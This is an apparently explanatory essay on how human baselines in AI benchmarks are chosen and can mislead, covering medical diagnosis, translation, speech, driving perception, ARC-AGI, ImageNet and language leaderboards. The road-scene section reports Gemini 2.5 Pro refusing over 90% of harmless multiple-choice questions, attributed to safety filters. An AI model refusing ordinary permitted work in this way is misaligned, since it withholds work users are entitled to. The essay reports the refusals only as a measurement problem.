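In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI system had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases, while experienced physicians averaged 20%. The announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described the AI as more than four times as accurate as the physicians.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) created a more realistic test than a multiple-choice exam by turning 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The physician or AI began with a two- or three-sentence summary, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with access to the case file supplied the answers, and a second model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

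The 21 physicians, from the United States and Britain, had between 5 and 20 years of clinical experience. They worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, which King and Nori said was to allow "a fair comparison to raw human performance". Neither the physicians nor the AI could get outside help, but this rule affected them very differently. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of medical text. Microsoft's system also had a single model play five roles, including a doctor who proposes diagnoses and another who challenges them, so it could simulate the kind of consultation that the physicians were not allowed to have.

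Forbidding internet searches made sense because the journal had published the cases with their diagnoses, but that doesn't justify forbidding textbooks or a conversation with a colleague. The published diagnoses could also have helped the AI if they were in its training data. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases separate partly to check for this.

The study did not measure how much help would have improved the physicians' results. If five physicians each had an independent 20% chance of finding the diagnosis, at least one would find it in 67% of cases (1 − 0.8⁵). As with the pooled mathematics teams, that figure is probably too high for five similar generalists. It may be too low for a team that includes the specialists these cases often require. Microsoft's result is strong evidence that the AI outperformed unaided generalists on rare and complicated cases, but not that it would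 outperform a hospital team.

The study handled the cost of tests better. The version of the system that scored 85.5% spent $7,184 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians, so it had more information. A cheaper version spent $2,397, less than the physicians, and kept most of the AI's lead with a score of 79.9%.

### Volunteers on a public forum

A human baseline can also be low because nobody asked the people to do their best. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that physicians had already answered on Reddit, a public discussion site. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. They rated 45% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'.

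Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looked at the answers. The physicians wrote 52 words on average and ChatGPT wrote 211. One physician replied "The answer simply is no" to someone worried about arm pain when sneezing. The physicians were unpaid volunteers who had no obligation to the people asking and no reason to write at length. Physicians replying to their own patients would have had a medical record, a professional duty and perhaps an existing relationship.

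Collins concluded instead that people often compare AI with an ideal doctor and forget how ordinary many real answers are. That is a fair point about the forum, because someone choosing between a reply on Reddit and one from ChatGPT would want to know how the two actually compare, including how much effort each involves. But the result is weak evidence of how well physicians can explain things or show concern. To test that, researchers could have paid physicians to write answers of about 200 words, or limited ChatGPT to 50.

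The result is now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots have improved greatly since 2023. Later research examined real clinics and physicians working with AI. In 2024 Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues studied physicians who received AI drafts of replies to their own patients. The physicians' replies became longer and they spent more time reading, but no less time replying.

### Translation and speech "parity"

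In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, but this claim depended on how researchers measured human performance. Raters scored the translations one sentence at a time, which hides mistakes such as translating a name in two different ways or choosing a pronoun that doesn't fit the previous sentence. Professional translators also use the rest of the article, so raters who saw only isolated sentences gave them no credit for part of their skill.

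Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. The judges had no significant preference for the human translation on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred it when they saw the same translations as whole documents. The main annual competition for machine translation began showing raters the surrounding document in 2019.

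The claim about speech depended on how carefully people had transcribed the recordings. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its speech recognition system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on two sets of telephone calls. The next year IBM had three transcribers work on the same recordings, added a quality check, and reported the best transcriber's result.

| Share of words wrong | Microsoft's system, 2016 | Microsoft's human baseline | IBM's human baseline |
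|---|---|---|---|
| Calls between strangers | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Calls between family and friends | 11.0% | 11.3% | 6.8% |

On the family calls, Microsoft's system made 3% fewer errors than the first human baseline but 62% more than the second. Some of that change comes from choosing the best of three people rather than from extra care. Later in 2017, Microsoft's system matched IBM's 5.1% on the calls between strangers. Both claims concern systems long out of date, but a transcriber working at normal speed is still a different baseline from one whose work gets an extra check.

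### Road scenes in stills and moving images

The way a test displays information can also matter. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) showed people and more than 25 AI models a series of road scenes and asked seven multiple-choice questions about each, such as whether the car was turning or speeding up. Some people saw a collage of still frames, as the models usually did, while others saw the frames as a moving image.

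The study reports that people scored 65% with moving images and 56% with collages, while the best model scored 57%. Changing only the display people saw would therefore have moved the model from well below the human baseline to very slightly above it.

The individual results make this less certain. Five people saw moving images and three different people saw collages, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups. The collage viewers scored 63%, 57% and 54%. Their average of 58% is just above the model's score. However, the viewer who scored 63% has the same results as one of the moving-image viewers on all 11 measures, which looks like a copying error. Without that person, the collage average falls to 55.5%, just below the model's score.

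On a scale from 0 to 1, the collage viewers averaged 0.35 when judging whether a car was speeding up or slowing down, and the moving-image viewers averaged 0.32, even though moving images should help most with that question. The study's evidence that movement helped people is therefore weaker than the headline figures suggest. A better test would show each person some scenes in each format, in random order, and give video to any model that can process it.

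Some of the models' low scores were unrelated to what they could see. GPT-4o often chose the option "do not apply / none of the above" and scored 42%, compared with 55% for its smaller version, GPT-4o-Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to answer more than 90% of the questions, so the researchers excluded it. They attributed the refusals to safety filters and used the same prompt for every model to keep conditions identical. This made the models easier to compare but left GPT-4o's competence unknown.

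### The dilemma of fair conditions

These cases might suggest a simple rule, which is to give people and machines exactly the same test. Firestone points out that this is sometimes "impossible or undesirable". The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. A gap in scores shows a difference in ability only if the test conditions did not cause the gap.
2. Identical conditions are the obvious way to rule that out.
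3. People and machines take in information and respond in different ways, so identical conditions can be unnatural for one side and hide part of its ability.
4. If each side works under its own natural conditions, the conditions differ and may have caused the gap.
5. Therefore neither kind of test can show a difference in ability.

Experiments on image recognition support the third premise. Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed people and neural networks smaller and smaller pieces of a picture. People's accuracy fell suddenly below a certain size, while the networks' declined gradually, which suggested that the two recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy fell suddenly too, so a fair comparison required different pictures for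 people and networks.

In other cases, it is better to make the conditions more alike. Some older networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as crossword puzzles. People wouldn't describe the patterns that way, but the networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People whom Zhou and Firestone asked to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

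Researchers do not have to settle the matter with a single test, so the argument's conclusion is too strong. They can run several tests under different conditions and see whether the gap changes. If it persists when the machine has human limits, when people have the machine's limits, and when each side has a version of the task that suits it, the test conditions probably do not explain it. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks of a type common at the time did little better than chance. Poor human eyesight could not explain why people did better, and both sides chose between the same two answers.

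A harder problem is deciding what is a test condition and what is part of the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used an alphabet in a shuffled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

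Millière and Rathkopf think the need to count could explain the gap, since people can look back at the shuffled alphabet to keep track. The models should have a counting tool if the test is meant to measure analogical reasoning alone, but not if it is meant to measure whether they can solve unfamiliar puzzles unaided, because counting is then part of the task. More data can show how much the tool helps, but researchers have to decide what they want to measure.

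### When human participants use AI

Researchers face the same dilemma when deciding whether human participants may use AI. Many programmers now work with an AI assistant, so researchers who ban it would be measuring them without one of their usual tools. If researchers allow AI, part of the human baseline comes from a machine.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well AI can build other AI systems for businesses, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. The builder has to question a simulated customer to find out what the business needs. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. The people could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an AI agent that ran the same model.

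| Task | Lower human score | Higher human score | AI agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
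| Average | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Srivastava and colleagues introduced this comparison by noting that "non-AI baselines are rare" in tests of AI agents. But the people in their baseline used AI, so the comparison comes closer to measuring what a person adds to Opus 4.8. It can't show whether the agent matches unaided programmers. Across all attempts, people with the model averaged 0.58 and the agent averaged 0.54.

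Even that small difference may not come from the people, because they used Claude Code while the agent ran in software the researchers had built. Software can make a large difference. On a stricter measure, the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in Claude Code and 45% in the researchers' software, with comparable instructions. However, the agent's averages include only successful attempts, which makes it look better. People contributed most clearly by questioning the customer, uncovering 83% of the requirements compared with 59% for Opus 4.8.

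A baseline of people with AI also changes whenever the AI improves. At the extreme, a participant could hand the whole task to the AI, and the researchers would be comparing the AI with itself. Even when the instructions forbid AI, an unsupervised "human" baseline may include some, because participants who work online can use it without permission. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a paid summarising task.

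*TasteVal* avoided part of the problem by having the same AI write the code for both its experts and the AI systems it tested, so the main difference was who chose the experiments. AppSci-Bench did not test people working without AI, so it has no unaided baseline. Srivastava and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, but they compared the human scores only with the agent in their own software. Comparing the human scores with the Claude Code runs, on the same measure, would better show how much of the mixed result depended on having a person involved.

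## Tasks that favour humans and tasks that favour machines

A comparison can be unfair even under equal conditions, because the choice of tasks can decide the result. A pocket calculator would outscore almost everyone on a test of long division but fail a test of folding laundry. Test designers seldom choose such extreme tasks, but they also seldom draw tasks at random from everything people do, and their reasons for keeping or dropping tasks can favour one side.

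### Three ways to pick tasks

Designers may pick a task because people find it easy, because current AI models fail it, or because it is easy to score. A hypothetical pool of 100 tasks shows how these choices can affect a comparison. Both a person and an AI system can do 50 of the tasks, only the person can do another 20, only the AI system can do a different 20, and neither can do the last 10. Each can therefore complete 70 tasks.

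| Tasks in the test | Number of tasks | Person's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Those the person can do | 70 | 100% | 71% |
| Those the AI fails | 30 | 67% | 0% |
| Those with an easily checked answer | 50 | 62% | 88% |

The last row assumes that the AI can do 44 of the easily checked tasks and the person 31. The person could do better instead, but one reason to expect an AI advantage is that a computer can mark millions of attempts at such tasks, so developers can train AI on them.

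When a benchmark includes only tasks that current models fail, those models score 0% because of the selection, so the score adds no new information about them. A later model with different weaknesses may score well immediately because the tasks were not chosen for its failures, even if it is no better across the full pool of candidate tasks.

When ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first prize for ARC-AGI-3, it described the benchmark's puzzle games as easy for humans but hard for today's AI.

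### Human eyes and a car's sensors

Driving has the same problem because it consists of many tasks that suit people and machines to different degrees. *Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017) rated human drivers against radar (which uses radio waves), lidar (which uses laser pulses) and cameras.

| Ability | Human | Radar | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
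| Classifying objects | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Estimating distance | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Detecting edges | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Tracking lanes | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Range | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Bad weather | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Darkness | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |

People and radar each have the better rating in three rows and tie in two, so dropping a single row could put one ahead of the other. A car with all three sensors has at least one good rating in every row. Schoettle nevertheless gave people the advantage in sensing, perception and reasoning, and noted that a car could match human senses only by combining its sensors' readings.

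The machine ratings are out of date because they describe the equipment of 2017. At that time, Schoettle could still cite CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, as evidence that computers were worse than people at perceiving variable images. The human ratings are less dated because human eyes haven't changed.

Schoettle also calculated the highest speed from which each driver could stop within its range of vision on a dry road. A person who can see an object 1,000 m away by day could stop from 405 km/h, but at night, with dipped headlights and a range of 75 m, only from 85 km/h. An automated car with a radar range of 250 m could stop from 210 km/h at any hour. The person would therefore rank ahead of the machine in a daytime test but behind it at night. The daytime figure also overstates human ability, because seeing an object is much easier than judging how quickly the gap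 is closing.

Schoettle included two crash scenarios among the examples because real automated vehicles had failed in similar ones. In the calculations, however, the machine had about as much time to spare as the human in one scenario and about a second more in the other. Schoettle assumed that both drivers would make the right decision, which may have removed the part of the task that the real vehicles failed.

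### Braking delay and narrow streets

Roads can also favour humans. Wann (2024), in *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, argues that people designed road networks around the abilities of their own eyes and muscles. Wann accepts that automated vehicles stay in a motorway lane better than people do, without getting tired, distracted or impatient. But in an old European city, a two-way street may be too narrow for two cars to pass, and the drivers have to agree who goes first.

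Drivers usually work out who goes first with a slight change of speed or a wave of the hand. If there are queues in both directions, they often follow an unwritten rule that two or three cars go through before the other side takes its turn. Wann doubts that people would give way to a driverless car, since they couldn't make eye contact with a driver. Teaching the car to push in would only copy the behaviour of aggressive drivers.

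According to Wann, people are especially good at reading what others intend. An attentive driver treats a child holding a parent's hand differently from a child who has let go while the parent is on the phone. A cyclist who glances back is probably about to move across the lane. Drivers can move their eyes to check such details, and each look takes about a fifth of a second.

Two tests can be used to compare a human driver with an automated car. The first measures the delay before braking. Schoettle used 1.6 seconds for an alert person and 0.5 seconds for an automated vehicle, although the second figure was an estimate based on conversations with people who knew the technology. At 30 m/s, the person travels 48 m before braking and the automated car 15 m, so this test strongly favours the machine.

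The second test is a narrow street with 15 oncoming cars, one every four seconds. A person who takes a turn after three cars waits 12 seconds. A machine that can't negotiate waits a minute for the road to clear, so the person wins. These waiting times are invented, but they follow from the behaviour Wann describes.

If the tests are combined into one score, which driver comes out ahead depends on how the tests are weighted. Suppose the machine gets 100 for braking and 40 for the street, and the person gets 60 and 90. With equal weights, the person leads by 75 to 70. If braking counts for 60%, the machine leads by 76 to 72. A designer who weighted tasks by how often they arise would probably favour the street, while one who weighted them by the harm a failure can cause would favour braking.

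Wann's article is an argument, not an experiment, and it describes the vehicles of about 2023. Wann also acknowledges that there is little research on how drivers read one another's intentions. Still, the article points to a limit of the crash comparisons in American cities. More than half of Waymo's miles in the Insurance Institute's study came from Phoenix, which has the kind of grid layout that Wann says automated vehicles handle well. A lower crash rate there doesn't show how the same cars would perform on medieval streets. Wann was also uneasy about cycling in front of an automated vehicle, and the study's three Waymo crashes with cyclists are too few to show whether that worry was justified.

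### Pedestrians and traffic signs at a distance

Even among very simple visual questions, the choice of question can change whether people or AI models score higher. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) showed people and AI models road scenes, some photographed and some from a driving simulator, with the important object between 5 m and 50 m away. The questions could be answered by looking at the picture, without any reasoning.

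The 23 human participants answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.4% for the best small models. Guessing would have scored 37%. The averages conceal very different results for different tasks:

| Question | People | Best small model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which traffic sign is this? (simulator) | 82.6% | 86.4% | 20% |
| What colour is the traffic light? (simulator) | 93.9% | 82.4% | 33% |
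| Is anyone crossing the road? (simulator) | 95.7% | 71.5% | 50% |
| Which of the truck's indicators is on? (simulator) | 80.4% | 47.8% | 33% |
| Which way is the person walking? (photographs) | 92.0% | 51.6% | 50% |

A test of traffic signs alone would have shown no clear difference between the best small model and people, since the model's slight lead could be due to chance. Every model would have failed a test of walking direction, because none could reliably tell which way a person was walking even from 5 m away, whereas people were nearly perfect up to 30 m.

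Ease of scoring also shaped the test, and in this case it favoured the humans. Theodoridis and colleagues generated the questions about photographs automatically from the labels in an existing collection. The collection had no labels for traffic lights or signs, so these questions left out the two types that the models handled best.

The results apply to a narrow group of models. The researchers tested nine freely available ones, each with fewer than four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because the computers in cars can't run large models. All nine came from a ranking published in March 2025. A model with 78 billion parameters scored 66.1%, and it also did no better than guessing on walking direction. These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, and no evidence about the purpose-built perception systems in driverless taxis.

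### Human groups on a common scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into the problem of task selection on a larger scale. It wanted to place groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models, using scores from 38 different tests. Its method came from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, who had estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. In simplified form:

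expected score = σ(capability − difficulty)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon formula. The Lab treated each human group as if it were another model.

The difficulty of a test on this scale depends mainly on how much AI models struggle with it. For example, a common-sense test might have a difficulty of 3, because models do badly on it, and a science test a difficulty of 2. An average person who scores 84% on the common-sense test would get a capability of about 4.7, while a specialist who scores 70% on the science test would get 2.8. The average person appears far more capable than the specialist, although neither has taken the other's test.

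Something similar happened with the real data. When the Lab included all 38 tests, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and experts in their own fields. The average people's scores came mostly from common-sense tests, which were hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult technical tests. The Lab therefore removed eight tests and kept those on which broadly the same things are hard for people and AI, mainly in science and technology.

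The order then looked sensible, with average people at a capability of 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the experts, so the Lab concluded that AI had reached expert level in 2025. That conclusion applies only to the kind of test kept after the selection. The Lab restricts it to technical and scientific skills, and warns that such tests leave out the ambiguity, social context and long stretches of work that real jobs involve.

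A sensible order is also weak evidence that the scale is right, because the Lab had removed tests that produced a strange order. Missing data probably caused much of that strangeness. Most human groups had only two to four scores each, and one of the scores for skilled generalists came from a single doctoral student. When the Lab filled some of the gaps with estimated scores instead of dropping tests, most of the expert groups moved back above average people. Giving the same people both common-sense and technical tests would be better than removing tests or estimating scores.

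The top of the scale is already out of date. The strongest model it included was GPT-5, and the Lab forecast that AI would reach the level of top performers by October 2027. That forecast now looks too late, because GPT-6 Astra has since solved 98% of the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, one of the two hardest tests on the scale.

### How the ARC-AGI tests set their baselines

The ARC-AGI tests began as a search for tasks that people can do and AI can't. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few examples. The human baseline depends heavily on whether it represents one person or a group. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reports that on ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers scored 77% individually, while a human panel scored 98%.

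ARC-AGI-2's designers made sure that people had solved every task, so humans as a group score 100% by construction. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, estimated individual performance. Nine or ten people attempted each task in one of the main test sets, and on average about 4.8 solved it, so the average participant scored at most 53%. GPT-5.2 had already beaten that figure. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, which is superhuman relative to the average participant but below the group's 100%.

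ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more careful study for the puzzle games. The foundation brought 458 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid each person about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished, and allowed one attempt per game. It revised or removed games that proved too difficult, and at least two people finished each remaining game.

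"100% solvable by humans" therefore describes the selected games, not a typical player. In the 25 games with published results, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 succeeded. The rule that two people must finish is also fairly lenient. If ten people try a game that only one person in five can finish, there is a 62% chance that at least two will finish it.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the scoring rule squared the ratio of the baseline's action count to the AI's. An AI that took twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scored 25%, and one that took ten times as many scored 1%. If performance follows a bell curve, the second-best of ten people is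 about one standard deviation above average, so an AI could have matched the typical untrained human and still scored well below 100%.

ARC Prize later changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions, the median player 30 and the AI 40. The AI's score on that level rises from 25% to 56% without any change in its play. Across the whole test, the new baseline and a higher limit on the score for each level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

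Some features of the scoring favour machines. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so an AI can reason for any length of time between moves and use tools without losing points. People don't lose points for thinking either, but they had to fit it into a 90-minute session.

Models scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8% by July, and scores rose abruptly from September. The table combines figures from ARC Prize with those that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported for the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. The highest scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from a setup that also preserves their reasoning from one move to the next.

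| Model | Release or test date | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

A score of 100% means that the AI completed every level at least as efficiently as the median player, so GPT-6.2 Astra matches or beats that human baseline on every level. No model has scored 100% in the standard setup. The more generous setup is arguably closer to the human conditions, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

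### Are human-easy tests unfair?

An AI developer could fairly complain that a test made only of tasks people can do is biased against machines, because its designers remove the tasks that people fail but not those that machines fail. Designers could equally make people look incapable by testing only long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 had already solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, when it did so badly on the benchmark's puzzle games.

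The usual reply is that these tests expose gaps that matter in practice, because most jobs include steps that people find too easy to mention. Suppose an AI and a person each do a job with 20 necessary steps, 18 hard and two easy. The AI has a 99% chance of completing each hard step but only a 60% chance on each easy one, while the person has a 95% chance on each hard step and 99.9% on each easy one. If the steps are independent, the AI finishes the whole job 30% of the time and the person 40%, even though the AI is better at 18 of the 20 steps. People may also fail to check the easy steps, since they don't expect anyone to get them wrong.

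That reply is convincing when the test resembles the work. A self-driving car that can't tell which way a pedestrian is walking has a serious defect, however well it reads signs and however easy people find the question. The reply is less convincing for abstract puzzle games, which nobody needs a machine to finish. Their value as tests depends on whether they reveal a general weakness in learning new things.

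OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6's score by letting it retain its reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 finished all six with these settings. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had also finished it. Part of the apparent gap in learning therefore came from the test setup, which had limited the model's memory, but GPT-5.6 still scored far below the human baseline after the change.

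A low score on a test that people find easy is also easy to overinterpret. In 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called the result "clear evidence" that leading models had far less than human-level general intelligence, but said that a high score would not be evidence of the opposite. This asymmetry is partly justified, because a single task that most people can do and a machine can't shows that the machine lacks some human ability. But it doesn't show how large the overall difference is, because the test's designers looked for tasks of that kind.

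Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI are becoming difficult to find. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people also struggle to come up with such ideas, so the designers may find it hard to keep their rule that ordinary people can solve every task in the test.

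## Answer keys, ceilings and uncertainty

People usually write a test's answer key, which researchers then use to score both machines and other people. A participant who disagrees with the key loses the mark, even when the key is wrong.

### A key that is 5% wrong

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A careful person gives the right answer 98% of the time. A machine has learned from thousands of similar questions labelled by the people who wrote the key. It correctly answers 96% of the 950 questions with a correct key. On the other 50, it gives the same wrong answer as the key 30 times because it has learned the writers' habits.

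| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 950 correct answers in the key | 931 | 912 |
| Matches with the 50 wrong answers in the key | 0 | 30 |
| Score | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| Share of answers that are actually right | 98.0% | 93.2% |

Graded against the key, the machine outscores this person, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. To outscore the person, it must repeat at least 20 of the key's mistakes. If it repeated none, it would score 91.2% and stay behind.

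Errors in the answer key also lower the test's useful ceiling. Someone who knew everything would score 95%, so a higher score would require matching some of those errors.

### One annotator and the 5.1% error rate

A well-known human baseline comes from the ImageNet challenge, a competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph and was marked correct if one of them matched the answer key. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared that year's winner, Google's GoogLeNet, with two people.

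| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's error rate | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet performed worse than the first annotator but better than the second. The first annotator's 5.1% error rate became the standard figure for human performance.

Many of the first annotator's errors came from difficulties with the categories or the answer key rather than from poor eyesight. About 37% involved fine distinctions, such as those among more than 120 breeds of dog, and 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. Another 16% involved photographs that showed several listed objects, when the key accepted only one. The researchers judged the key plainly wrong on only about five of the 1,500 images.

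In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) and described it as the first published case of a program surpassing people on this challenge. That was 0.16 percentage points below the annotator's 5.1%, or about two images in 1,500. Sampling error alone gives the annotator's rate a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. This interval accounts only for the choice of images, and the second annotator's result suggests that the choice of person mattered more.

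He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Others have repeated the comparison without that caution. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives an error rate of about 5% for "a trained human". It also says ResNet was the first to beat people, when it won the 2015 competition with an error rate of 3.57%, although He and colleagues had already reported 4.94%.

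### Better labels and more people

The process that produced the ImageNet answer key made odd answers more likely. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators saw a photograph with one proposed label and judged whether it was valid, rather than choosing the best label themselves. In one photograph, a groom and a gown are prominent in the foreground, but the label in the key is "picket fence" because of the fence behind them.

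A model trained on more than a million labels from this process can learn which object the key is likely to list. *Are we done with ImageNet?* looked for this effect by collecting new human labels for the test images. Recent models had improved much less when scored against the new labels than against the original key, as one would expect if some of their progress had come from learning patterns specific to that key.

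Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, corrected the answer key and tested more people. Three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 answers that 72 models had given to about 40,000 images, and marked every acceptable one as correct. They found that 18.2% of the original ImageNet images they reviewed had more than one right label. Five of the researchers then trained for the test, wrote a guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds.

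Each of the five people labelled 2,000 images. Half came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected in much the same way. People and models had one guess per image, and a guess counted as correct if it matched any acceptable label.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | 97.0–99.1% |
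| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% |

Three of the five people beat the best model on ImageNet, and all five beat it on ImageNetV2. Under the new scoring, all five also outperformed the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 percentage points, although those models had beaten one annotator under the old scoring.

Both the answer key and the people had changed, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed to the reversal. The five people had 100 example photographs per category to consult, while the earlier annotators had 13. The evidence that even the best person beat the best model on ImageNet is also modest. The p-value was 0.037, without correcting for the choice of the best of five people.

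The new key could also favour the people, because they helped to write it. Three of them had seen the test images before, although they then avoided them for six months. All five reviewed the final labels, with their answers and the models' mixed together and unmarked. If they shared a mistaken belief about a breed of terrier, the key could contain the same mistake. But the two people who had not seen the images before both beat the best model, so memory of the images is unlikely to explain the human lead.

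*When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining mistakes of later models that scored above 97% on a version of ImageNet with several acceptable labels per image. Nearly half of these "mistakes" turned out to be acceptable answers, so even the corrected answer key needed more correction. About 40% were obviously wrong. When scores are this high, a few disputed labels can decide whether a person or a model ranks first.

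### Human baselines on language leaderboards

Researchers made similar claims about language. SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks, and SQuAD, a reading test, ranked AI systems alongside a human baseline. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth on SuperGLUE and 30th on the second version of SQuAD. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers had produced these rankings.

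Some answers in SuperGLUE were wrong. One passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gave "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. In another task, the key accepted "mass of the object" but rejected "the object's mass", so a reader who judged the two phrases the same way would be marked wrong on one of them.

Systems can sometimes match an answer key through accidental patterns. In one kind of task, the system must decide whether a first sentence supports or contradicts a second. Declerck and colleagues cite research in which models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. Crowd workers had often used negative words when writing contradictions, so models could use those words to predict the answer. People taking the test had no training data from which to learn this pattern.

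On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, so the choice of questions alone could explain the system's lead. Disclosed pay for the human participants ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across tasks, and low pay may have discouraged careful work.

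In the first version of SQuAD, the human baseline came from comparing one worker's answer with those of other workers. Disagreement between people therefore counted as human error, which probably made the baseline too low.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but that the same flaws prevented them from claiming that people were better. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the old human scores are no more reliable.

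### When a professional's work is the standard

Using the human result as the standard creates the opposite problem, because the human then can't fail. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis, along with the work a professional produced for each. An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

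| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

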